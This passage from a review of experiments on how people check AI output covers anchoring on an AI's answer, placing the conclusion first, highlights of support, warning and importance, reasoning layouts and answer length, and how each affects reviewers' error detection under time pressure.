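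SPIIN varied the content of the summary but not its position. Its results imply that a slanted summary in an AI report can sway even expert reviewers, at least when they read only the summary. The effect was modest, and the lower limit of its confidence interval was close to zero.

### An AI answer and a time limit

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) came closer to the hurried reviewer's job in *Deciding Fast and Slow* by planting errors and limiting people's time. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a class, based on ten facts such as past failures, absences and weekly study time. The workers then judged 36 students with an AI system's prediction on the screen. They were told the system was 85% accurate. In eight cases where the system was right, the researchers reversed its prediction to create errors that a trained worker had a fair chance of catching.

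Workers rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds for each student and 67% when they had 25 seconds. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the system about 10% of the time regardless of the time limit. The extra time therefore raised the detection rate without making workers more suspicious of the system in general.

Workers found the system's own mistakes harder to spot than the planted ones, so tests that use planted errors can overstate how well reviewers perform. Seven of the 28 unaltered predictions were wrong. Workers disagreed with 10% of the 28, or about three per person, so they caught at most 40% of the real mistakes, even if they never rejected a correct prediction.

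A second experiment, with 479 people, included a group that never saw the AI's predictions. All participants knew three useful facts that the system lacked. On cases where the system was wrong and not confident, the group without predictions got 62% right. Another group had the same 25 seconds for these cases but saw the prediction, and got 38% right. Each case had two possible answers, so getting one of these right meant rejecting the system's answer, and seeing that answer reduced how often people caught these errors by about 24 percentage points.

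Overall accuracy barely showed this effect, staying between 61% and 62% in every group, because correct predictions helped people. Rastogi and colleagues tried to raise accuracy by giving people 25 seconds when the system's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, but this did no better than giving everyone 17.5 seconds. Telling people that the longer times went with low confidence raised their accuracy on low-confidence, wrong predictions to 44%, still well below that of people who saw no prediction.

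### Whether to put the conclusion first

A checker has to know what a report claims before they can test it. An employee who reads at the start of a report on merging customer records that the company can switch tonight can ask what would make that a mistake. The merge might have combined two different customers, for example, so they can look for the rule used to match records. If the report is in chronological order, they learn how many records each table holds before they know what decision depends on those numbers. Skimmers also favour openings, so they are likely to read a conclusion on the first line.

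This assumes that the reader wants to test the claim. A reader who hopes to approve the work may take a clear first sentence as a reason to stop reading, and in that case the clarity does harm. Even a conscientious reader may anchor on the opening claim.

The 24-point drop that Rastogi and colleagues found compares people who saw the AI's answer with people who never did, so it doesn't measure the effect of putting the conclusion first. A report contains its conclusion in either format, and most reviewers will look for it before they approve anything. Moving it from the end to the beginning should therefore matter less than removing it. In the search experiment, position had a small effect on attitudes, and the shopping experiment suggests that this effect may disappear for people who go on to read the evidence.

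The disagreement is about what reviewers do after the first paragraph. Putting the conclusion first should raise the detection rate if it helps reviewers find the passages that could prove the conclusion wrong, and lower the rate if it leads them to stop reading. Both probably happen, depending on the reviewer and the day.

None of these experiments tested how the position of the conclusion affects the number of errors people catch when they review a long report on an AI agent's work under a deadline. Researchers have tested summaries and highlighting on law students, and programmers read a kind of summary at the top of every pull request, but neither isolates the effect of a report's order.

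An experiment to test whether reviewers catch more errors when the conclusion comes first or last would not be hard to design, but it would need many people. Half of the reviewers would get the conclusion first and half would get it last, with the same words in both versions. Some reports would contain an error that readers could find in the body but not in the conclusion, and others would be correct, to measure false alarms. If the true detection rates were 70% and 60% and everyone reviewed one faulty report, each group would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of a significant result.

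### Writing the conclusion last and showing it first

With AI, the order in which text is written matters as well as the order in which it is read. A human author usually knows the conclusion before writing the opening line, but a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it. If the model writes "The company can switch tonight" before it has worked through the problem, that sentence is a guess, and everything after it depends partly on that guess.

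In *Two TLDRs Are Better Than One*, Miranda (2026) was managing several coding agents at once and had told them to end each response with a TLDR, so that they would write it after their reasoning. A TLDR ("too long; didn't read") is a one-line summary. But one view in the coding tool hid the end of long responses, including the summary. Moving the summary to the top would have made it visible but, in Miranda's view, worse.

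Miranda's solution was to have the agent write a quick preview, then its response, then a final summary based on that response. Miranda labels the preview and the summary differently and tells the agent to ignore the preview when writing the summary. Otherwise, Miranda warns, models tend to copy the preview to the end even if their reasoning has reached a different conclusion.

These are one user's impressions, without any measurements. The fix also has an awkward result for people who skim, since it puts the guess at the top, where they will look, and the better summary at the bottom, where they may not. A program can avoid this by separating the order of writing from the order of display:

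1. The agent does the work and reasons about the result.
2. It writes the body of the report.
3. It writes the conclusion from the finished body.
4. The program moves the conclusion to the top before anyone reads the report.

Many current models already do part of this, because they produce a reasoning trace before the visible answer. A conclusion on the first line of their answer can therefore rest on a lot of earlier work, such as hours spent merging a database. But a conclusion written before the body can still leave out something that comes up only when the agent describes its method, such as the email rule, so steps 2 and 3 are worth keeping even for models that reason first.

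Writing the conclusion last may make it more accurate, but it does nothing about anchoring when the conclusion is wrong.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy for anchoring is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI system flagged the findings it rated likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start. The other eight gave a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the flags and could revise their diagnosis.

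Radiologists who saw the flags before giving a diagnosis marked 71% of flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who saw them afterward. The gap was larger for findings that were not urgent (76% versus 65%) than for those that needed immediate care (67% versus 65%), perhaps because the radiologists looked harder when more was at stake.

The flags themselves strongly affected what radiologists marked. The system flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, and everyone could also see the confidence figure. Radiologists who saw everything at once marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. In the other group, the rates were 25% and 40%. A few points of confidence shouldn't make that much difference, so the radiologists seem to have responded to the flag.

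To see whether independence helped people catch errors, Fogliato and colleagues looked at the findings on which they expected experts to agree most.

| Accuracy of the radiologists | Saw flags immediately | Diagnosed first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The pattern fits anchoring, but with so few radiologists the differences are well within the margin of error. Accuracy across all findings was 91% and 90%, but only 7% of the findings were present, so marking every finding absent would have scored 93%.

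Both groups averaged about three minutes per X-ray, so diagnosing first didn't take longer. The reason may be that people who diagnosed first paid little attention to the AI afterwards. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and revised only about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They found its advice useful for 17% of the X-rays, against 36% in the other group. People can also anchor on their own early judgement. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists on most measures, so ignoring it made diagnoses less accurate.

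Other evidence is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they made their own decision before seeing it. They also cite one by Green and Chen, in which deciding first improved accuracy marginally, and an earlier study of their own, which found no anchoring and no difference in performance. All three experiments tested members of the public rather than specialists.

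The employee wouldn't merge the databases by hand first, so they would need a lighter version of this remedy. Before opening the report, they could write down how they would decide that two records belong to the same customer. This might make them more likely to notice a matching rule that uses only email addresses. That is a guess from the X-ray experiment, though, and listing checks is a different task from making a diagnosis.

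### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical option is to leave out the AI's answer. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each option without necessarily recommending one. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this on 302 people who judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high.

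The system measured the evidence with a formula. For an option h and a feature x of the house, the weight of evidence is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are very well built but only 20% of other houses are. Good construction is then three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is log 3, which is positive and supports "high". A feature that is less common among high-priced houses than among others gets a negative weight and counts against "high". A feature with a weight of zero supports neither side.

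One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer. A third group saw the evidence for all three prices, also without the answer. Everyone judged 12 houses, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when the AI was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
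| Answer and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence for the hidden answer only | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for every option, no answer | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the answer and showing evidence for every option cut the miss rate by about 21 points, but it also raised the rate of departing from correct answers by about 7 points. The time people took did not change significantly. Hiding the answer without showing the alternatives did much worse. In a smaller follow-up where people explained their choices, many who saw neither the answer nor the alternatives ignored the evidence, probably because it was hard to interpret without knowing which price it supported.

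Whether the third design is worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong. If p is the share of wrong answers, the design prevents 21p misses per 100 cases and adds 7(1 − p) needless rejections, so it prevents more misses than it adds rejections when p is above 0.25. Half of the AI's answers about the houses were wrong, so the design did well there. The agent in the earlier example was wrong 10 times in 100, so the design would prevent about two misses and add about six needless rejections. That is still worthwhile if a miss does more than three times as much harm as a needless rejection, as it surely would with a customer database.

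However, the evidence comes from the same system as the answer. For one house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". All the participants chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and leave it as an open problem.

The problem would be larger with an agent's report, because an agent has to think of the objections to its own work, whereas the house-price system could compute a weight for every feature and every price. A report on the merged database could list the reasons not to switch yet beside the 212 passing tests. An employee who read there that couples sometimes share an email address would probably catch the mistake, but an agent that had thought of this would probably not have merged the couples' accounts.

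## Experiments that highlight parts of a text

A designer could highlight the agent's report about the customer database in three ways. Support highlights mark claims the reader can check against a source, so "All 212 tests pass" might appear in the same colour as the matching line of the test log. Warning highlights mark text that may be wrong, such as a number the model generated with low confidence. Importance highlights mark text the reader shouldn't skip, whether or not it is correct.

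The published results seem to contradict each other. People with highlights missed more errors than people without them in one experiment, caught more in another, and finished sooner with equally good work in a third. Each experiment used a different kind of highlight, which may explain the disagreement.

### Highlights that show support

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested a way of prompting a model called Highlighted Chain of Thought. It works in three steps:

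1. The model repeats the question and puts tags around the key facts, meaning phrases without which nobody could answer it.
2. The model answers step by step and tags each phrase that draws on one of those facts.
3. A program turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a phrase in the answer back to the question.

To test whether this helps people check answers, the researchers collected 120 answers from several models, half of them wrong. Some were to arithmetic word problems and others to questions about a passage of text. The researchers made a second copy of each answer without the tags. They randomly assigned 63 students to see either only highlighted answers or only plain ones, and each student judged ten answers as correct or incorrect. The wording was the same in both versions, so any difference between the groups should come from the colour. Students had at most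 two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or look anything up.

| | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights made checking about 25% faster. Students with highlights recognised more of the correct answers but flagged only 55% of the wrong ones, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

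This could mean that the highlights made students worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or only more willing to accept answers. The d′ measure from the skimming experiments can separate the two. If flagging a wrong answer counts as a hit and flagging a correct one as a false alarm, d′ was about 1.4 with plain answers and 1.1 with highlights. Both effects seem to have occurred, though a d′ calculated from group averages is only approximate.

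The fall in detection is also more certain than the gain on correct answers. Scores varied a lot from student to student. If the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point fall is roughly 2.6 times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. The 5.7-point gain is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as flagged when a student ran out of time. Students with plain answers were slower, so this rule may have inflated their detection rate. Suppose highlights affected only speed, and timeouts were equally common for correct and wrong answers. About 6.7% of plain answers would then have to time out to lower acceptance of correct answers from 84.5%, the rate with highlights, to 78.8%, the rate without them. Those timeouts would raise detection of wrong answers from 54.8% to only about 58%, well below the 72.2%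 observed with plain answers. Timeouts may have been more common on wrong answers, which can take longer to check, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Some wrong answers that students accepted suggest why the highlights misled them. One question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". A student who counted only the highlighted field goals would have reached the same answer.

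In other cases the model highlighted the right facts and then made a mistake with them. A man had 90 towards a festival that cost 420, and a youth club would pay a fifth of the cost. The model worked out the club's share, 84, but didn't subtract it, so it answered that he still needed 330 instead of 246. In another problem it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Support highlights can show that a number came from the question, but not that the model used it correctly.

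### Higher accuracy with more errors let through

The students' results can make highlights look good or bad, depending on how often the model is wrong. Let p be the share of wrong answers. Highlights add 5.7 points of accuracy on correct answers and remove 17.4 points on wrong ones, so overall accuracy rises when

5.7(1 − p) > 17.4p,

which means when p is below 5.7/23.1, or about 25%.

Most models are wrong less often than that on the paper's tests. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong.

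| | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 45 |
| Correct answers rejected | 191 | 140 |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 82% |

The highlights raise accuracy by more than three points, and the number of errors that get through rises by more than half. The reviewer avoids 51 needless rejections at the cost of 17 extra misses. That is a good trade only if accepting a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. (Approving everything unread would still score 90%.)

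Nguyen and colleagues made a similar calculation for 17 sets of test questions, using each model's actual error rate. They estimate that highlights would raise the accuracy of human checking by 3.3 points on average. The clear exception was SpartQA, a test of spatial reasoning, where they estimate a loss of about two points. Models got 28% to 41% of those questions wrong even with the new prompting, so all of them were above the break-even point. The researchers conclude that highlights would still help with real datasets, which is correct for accuracy but not for misses.

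Models also make fewer mistakes when Highlighted Chain of Thought has them tag the key facts, but the improvement seems too small to offset the extra misses. On four arithmetic tests, the average accuracy of five models rose from 87.5% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 90.2%, which removes about a fifth of the wrong answers. Students accepted 45% of wrong answers with highlights and 28% without, so the technique would have to remove about 38% of wrong answers to keep misses from increasing. A company could get the better answers without the extra misses by having the model write the tags and then hiding them from the reviewer.

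Highlights look better when the reviewer doesn't have time to check every answer. In an hour, someone could check about 76 highlighted answers or 58 plain ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, the reviewer sees 7.6 errors with highlights and 5.8 without, and catches about 4.2 either way. So if the company uses the remaining answers unread, highlights don't reduce the number of errors caught. They do reduce it when the reviewer would have checked every answer anyway. This estimate assumes that the average times would stay the same with fewer wrong answers. It applies to a queue of short answers, because an employee with one long report can't make up for a missed error by moving on to the next report.

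### Highlights that warn of errors

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, used colour to make people more suspicious. Participants chose between two SUVs for a delivery business, and the better one had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment, 90 people looked up the measurements with either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on a language model. The model tended to get one car's cargo space wrong. On the task that included this car, 93% of search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of AI tool users.

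In the second experiment, 120 people used the AI tool. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes. The researchers coloured a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. One group saw both colours, one saw only red and one saw plain text. Everyone did two tasks on which the tool was mostly right and then one on which it was likely to be wrong.

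| What people saw | Correct choices on the error-prone task |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

People who saw plain text did worse than chance because the tool's wrong number led them to the wrong car. Red highlights roughly doubled the share who chose correctly, and accuracy on the two easier tasks stayed about the same.

The improvement came mostly from people asking again. Among those who began by asking the tool for a full comparison, people with plain text hardly ever followed up. With colours, about 21% followed up when the first answer was right (5 of 24 people) and 48% when it was likely to be wrong (15 of 31). The warnings therefore prompted follow-ups where they were most needed, but about half of the people with a likely wrong answer still didn't ask again. Asking again also worked unusually well, since the researchers had given the model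 the true measurements for every query except the first one in the last task. An employee who asks an agent to reconsider its report can't be sure that the agent has the correct data.

The same set-up meant that the wrong numbers were usually highlighted in red, so the experiment shows what people do when a warning system works. It provides little evidence about how people respond to a wrong number in green, or to one in plain text beside a red number. Green is a support highlight, and it did no visible harm here, probably because most of the green numbers were right.

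Outside such an experiment, a model's probabilities are a weak guide to its errors. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that these probabilities don't necessarily match how often the model is right, and that training on human preferences can make the mismatch worse. They also cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI code suggestions, in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code that the model had been least likely to write. This makes sense, because a model may split its probability between two equally good names for a variable but assign a high probability to a faulty calculation. But highlighting likely edits can also miss mistakes, because programmers usually overlook some of them. The comparison doesn't show how carefully people read the code that neither method would highlight.

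In one study of warning colours, Do and colleagues (2025) had 208 participants rate how much they trusted an answer and how easy it seemed to check, but did not measure detection.

Accenture, a consulting firm, and researchers at MIT tested warning highlights on people doing their normal kind of work. In *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, Chakraborty (2024), an Accenture executive, describes the experiment, in which 140 of the firm's research staff had 70 hours to write two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. One group saw highlights for correct text, possible errors and omissions; a second saw them only for possible errors and omissions; and a third saw none.

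The full set of highlights helped people find errors and omissions but made them slower. Highlighting only errors and omissions gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, according to Chakraborty. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the experimenters' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, also reports higher accuracy without significantly more time. Leaving out the highlights for correct text seems to have done little harm, which fits the view that support highlights do little to help people find errors. However, Chakraborty gives no figures, and the article is a commentary from a company that sponsors the magazine's AI coverage. The article also omits how well people caught errors that the tool failed to mark.

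The highlights did not make people feel more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. All three groups gave similar answers when asked about this. Chakraborty takes the result as evidence that people overestimate their ability to find errors. It could also mean that people relied on the highlights without learning from them, in which case they would be no better prepared to review an output without highlights.

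### What happens to errors without a highlight

In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a model to compare a summary with the document it came from. Their fact-checking tool marks unsupported words in red and suggests replacements in green. It also highlights the sentences in the document that support the rest of the summary.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 insert subtle errors, such as a changed date or name, into news summaries. Participants then had three minutes to check each summary against its article, using the tool for half of the summaries. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it. That is a large improvement, but only four people took part, the best of 23 who tried a qualifying task. Less skilled checkers might gain more from the tool or trust it too much. The researchers also did not report how many correct words participants flagged,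 so some of the gain could have come from flagging more words in general.

The tool misses many errors. When Krishna and colleagues ran it on summaries that eight models had written, with no errors planted, it marked about 40% of the wrong words. The share ranged from 23% to 57% across the models. When the tool marked a word, it was right 95% of the time.

A higher overall detection rate can therefore hide a fall in detection of the errors that the tool misses. Let s be the share of errors with a highlight, and let A and B be the detection rates for errors with and without one. Then

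overall detection = sA + (1 − s)B.

Suppose a tool highlights 40% of errors and reviewers catch all of those. If they caught 62% of errors without the tool, the share they catch of the remaining errors can fall from 62% to 37% before overall detection gets worse. A tool could therefore make reviewers much less careful with the rest of the text and still look successful when judged by overall detection.

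The results for GenAudit don't show whether this happened. On real errors in news summaries, the tool marked 55% of the wrong words. If it marked the same share in the experiment and people accepted all of its warnings, they found about 54% of the wrong words it missed, a somewhat smaller share than they found unaided. If they accepted only 90% of the warnings, they found about 66%, slightly more than unaided. The tool may also have marked a larger share of the planted errors than of real ones, in which case both estimates are too high.

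Errors that a tool doesn't highlight are a better test of a reviewer's contribution than the ones it highlights. When a tool's warnings are right 95% of the time, a program could make most of those corrections before anyone reads the summary. Reviewers are needed to catch what the tool misses, and highlights that draw their attention elsewhere make them more likely to miss it too. Code reviewers, for example, are drawn to lines that an automated review has already flagged.

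Marking more text would leave fewer errors unmarked, but it would also highlight more correct words. When Krishna and colleagues adjusted GenAudit to mark 60% of the wrong words instead of 40%, its precision (the share of marked words that are wrong) fell from 95% to 40%. In a 1,000-word summary with 40 wrong words, the narrower setting would mark about 17 words, 16 of them wrong. The broader setting would mark 60, 24 of them wrong, so the reviewer would check 43 more words to find eight more errors. The extra checking seems worthwhile for a medical record, but a reviewer in a hurry may start to ignore the highlights if most of them are on correct words.

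### Highlights that mark what is important

The same shading can work as a support highlight for one reader and an importance highlight for another. Thomson Reuters uses an AI model to write one-sentence summaries of legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. As the model writes, it gives some words of the complaint more weight than others. Shading the words by weight shows roughly where the summary came from.

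Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, tested this shading with two legally trained employees who checked the model's summaries. The shading cut the average time per complaint from 148 to 83 seconds. A simpler method, highlighting words in the complaint that also appeared in the summary, did not save time. In interviews, both employees said the weight-based shading made them trust the summaries more.

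The time saved is impressive for documents that can run from 10 to 100 pages. However, both checkers had to hand in work of acceptable quality, so the experiment did not measure how many mistakes they missed. The students with highlighted answers also checked faster and with more trust, but they missed more errors.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) used shading to mark importance. In the experiment, 206 law students read three complaints and answered questions about them, such as which state a company's address for service was in. The students saw the plain complaint, the complaint with shading, the complaint with a one-sentence AI summary, or all three together.

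Students with shading alone finished in just under 16 minutes on average, while those with the plain complaint took just over 22, so shading cut the time by 30%. The summary made no difference to speed. Students with both summary and shading seemed to work more slowly than students with shading alone, though that difference was less certain. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. A further test ruled out a difference of more than about seven points between the best and worst groups, but a smaller loss of accuracy remains possible.

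The summary may not have helped because a single sentence, such as the statement that the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt, doesn't contain the answers to detailed questions about the case. The success of the shading is harder to explain. Students who saw the shading did no better on the questions whose answers were shaded, and they gave similar wrong answers to everyone else. They were also no more confident in their work, although only about a third of the participants answered the question about confidence.

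Nielsen and colleagues suggest that students could tell when they had found the right passage and kept reading until they had, so shading would affect search time but not accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result may not carry over to error detection. A reviewer looking for mistakes, unlike a student looking for an address, can't tell when they have found them all. The students also had no time limit. The researchers expect that under a tight limit shading would raise accuracy instead of saving time, but a hurried reviewer might also read only the shaded words.

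The experiment did not test what happens when the AI is wrong. The researchers used only complaints for which two lawyers had judged the model's summary good enough to publish, so the shading probably came from cases the model had handled well. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, but their agreement with the company guaranteed academic freedom, and they registered the study in advance.

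Emphasizing some words could take attention away from others. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, looked for this effect in the same students' scrolling. The website recorded the top and bottom lines visible on the screen every second. Students who had the summary and the shading divided their time among the parts of a complaint almost the same way as students who had only the summary. In one of the three complaints, students with shading also worked through the text more uniformly.

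This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the shading did not make people skip whole sections. But scrolling shows only which screenful of text a person had in front of them. The scrolling data would look the same whether someone read both a shaded sentence and the one below it or only the shaded one. And if people finish sooner but divide their time in the same way, they spend less time on every part of the document, including the unshaded parts.

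Poorly chosen highlights can do harm. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights helped people classify texts faster and bad highlights made them less accurate. Gier and colleagues found that inappropriate highlights reduced reading comprehension. The simpler fading method in the GP-TSM study also reduced comprehension. When an agent highlights its own report, whatever caused it to make an error may also cause it to misjudge which parts are important.

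### Whether the kind of highlight explains the results

The meaning readers took from the colour explains much of the pattern. Seeing that an answer drew on facts from the question gave students a reason to accept it, while seeing a number in red gave shoppers a reason to look it up again. The law students' shading gave them no reason to accept or doubt anything, and their judgements did not change.

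But the experiments also differed in where the errors were. In the SUV task, the highlight was usually on the incorrect number itself, whereas in the arithmetic answers, the highlighted facts were often right and the mistake was in a step that used them. Perhaps people check coloured text and neglect the rest, whatever the colour is supposed to mean. If so, support highlights would be harmless as long as they covered the mistake.

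An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same colours and changing only the legend. Half the participants would read that colour marks text supported by the source, and half that it marks text to double-check. Some errors would be inside the coloured text and others outside it. If the meaning of the colour matters, the two groups should catch different numbers of the errors in the coloured text. If only position matters, the groups should do equally well, and both should miss more of the errors outside the coloured text than inside it.

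GenAudit suggests that highlighting supporting evidence needn't reduce error detection when the highlights come with warnings. Its users could see the evidence for each sentence and still found more errors than they did unaided. They also had a separate source to compare with the summary, and a model trained for fact-checking chose the highlights. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights, so a fact it overlooked, such as the third field goal, was likely to be missing from both.

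Support highlights and warning highlights probably wouldn't expose the flaw in the customer database. The sentence "The merge matches records on email address" is true, the agent's code supports it, and the model probably generated it with high confidence. The mistake is the decision the sentence describes. A fact-checker would leave the sentence unmarked or mark it as well supported.

An importance highlight could work better if the designer defined importance narrowly, such as any choice the agent made without asking that would change the result if it were wrong. The email rule meets that definition even if the agent sees nothing wrong with it, because the agent only has to recognise that it made a choice. Recognising a choice is probably easier for a model than finding its own mistakes, but none of these experiments tested such highlights.

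## Experiments on length, polish and the layout of reasoning

Besides highlighting parts of a report, a designer can change its text by making it longer or shorter, polishing the prose, or laying out the reasoning as a plan, smaller questions or a diagram. Most experiments on these changes have used short puzzles and school mathematics, where researchers can plant an error and know which step is wrong.

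### Six layouts for the same reasoning

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 students check reasoning traces that GPT-5 wrote in six layouts. In the plain layout, the model works through the problem step by step. In the plan-then-solve layout, it sets out the facts and a plan before carrying it out. The other four are a direct answer, five separate attempts with a vote among them, a series of smaller questions, and a general template that the model fills in.

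Wang, Xu and colleagues devised the plan layout in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) to stop GPT-3 from skipping steps, not to help readers find mistakes. A detailed version raised the model's average score on six arithmetic tests from 70% to 77%.

The example below adapts one of their problems. A dance class has 20 students. A fifth of them take contemporary dance, a quarter of the rest take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. What share take hip-hop? The right answer is 60%, but both versions contain the same added mistake. In the plain layout:

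> 1. A fifth of 20 students is 4, so 4 take contemporary dance.
> 2. A quarter of 20 students is 5, so 5 take jazz.
> 3. That leaves 20 − 4 − 5 = 11 students for hip-hop.
> 4. 11 out of 20 is 55%.

In the plan-then-solve layout:

> **Facts:** 20 students; 20% in contemporary dance; 25% in jazz.
>
> **Plan:** Find the number in contemporary dance, then the number in jazz. Subtract both from the total and convert the result to a percentage.
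>
> **Solution:** 20% × 20 = 4. 25% × 20 = 5. 20 − 4 − 5 = 11. 11/20 = 55%.
>
> **Answer:** 55%.

In the plain version, only the second line is wrong, because it takes a quarter of all 20 students instead of the 16 who remain. In the plan version, a reader could place the error in the list of facts, which omits "of the rest", or in the calculation that relies on that list. An experiment that accepts only one of these answers would score the other as wrong.

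Lim and colleagues planted errors in nine problems. Each student saw one of these problems in all six layouts, some with an error and some without. For each layout, the student picked the faulty step, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell. In the table, "couldn't tell" counts as noticing an error if the trace had one, and as a false alarm if it was correct.

| Layout | Planted errors noticed | Right step found, when the student picked a step | False alarms on correct traces |
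|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
| Five attempts with a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

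Students noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every layout, so there is no evidence here that a plan lowers the detection rate. The plan did make errors harder to locate, which matters much more to a reviewer who has to correct the work than to one who only has to accept or reject it. The table also counts students who picked the wrong step as having noticed the error, though some of them may have been suspicious of the trace without seeing the mistake.

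If the two layouts were equally good, a gap as large as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 would occur about 0.4% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence of a difference, but six layouts allow 15 such comparisons, so some gap was likely to look impressive. The difference in false alarms, two against five, could easily be chance.

Oddly, none of the 12 students who found the faulty step in the plan layout chose the right description of its error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in plain steps. Perhaps the errors planted in the plan layout were ambiguous, as in the dance example.

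The high detection rates are probably due largely to the experiment's design. A student who saw the same problem six times could notice that the answers disagreed, and students nearly always said the error they found changed the answer. The employee with the customer database gets only one report, so they have nothing to compare it with.

The study has other limits. Lim and colleagues recruited the students from courses that the principal investigator taught, set no time limit and used traces that averaged fewer than four steps. For questions about facts, they planted errors only in the smaller-questions and template layouts, so the results for plain steps and plans come from six arithmetic and logic problems. GPT-5 generated each layout from a different prompt, so the traces differed in wording and length as well as structure.

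### How people search long traces

Reasoning traces from current models can run to a hundred or more steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a faulty trace in an online survey and asked how they looked for the fault. Some read the initial plan first to see whether it was reasonable. Others went to the main assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Several complained that the trace was too long or had no summary. When the model went back and corrected itself, they lost track of which statements supported which conclusions.

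Nine people are too few to show which strategy is common or which works. Lim and colleagues also found that students agreed little about which step mattered most to the answer. Agreement was 0.30 for plain steps and 0.26 for plans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two reviewers may therefore catch more than one reviewer would, because they read different parts.

Chen and colleagues built a tool, ReasonDiag, that checks a reasoning trace automatically and draws a diagram of how errors spread from one step to the next. In interviews, 16 people tried it on two faulty traces and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Nobody did the same tasks without the tool, so the ratings can't show that it helped people catch more errors. In a separate test, the automatic checks found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences they marked were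 wrong, so a reviewer who followed every mark would mostly be checking correct sentences.

The interviews did reveal a kind of error that skimmers can miss. In one trace about a baseball player's statistics, the model recalled some figures and marked them as uncertain, but later steps repeated them as facts without new evidence. A reader who starts near the end would see only the confident version. A conclusion-first report could hide the doubt in the same way if the agent mentions it only in the body.

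### Response length

A shorter output leaves a hurried reader less to skip, but it may omit what they need to find a mistake. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked for a middle ground. They had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, a widely used test of critical thinking. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the answers, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the sound analysis unchanged.

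| Length of answer | Wrong answers flagged (95% confidence interval) | Correct answers flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% |

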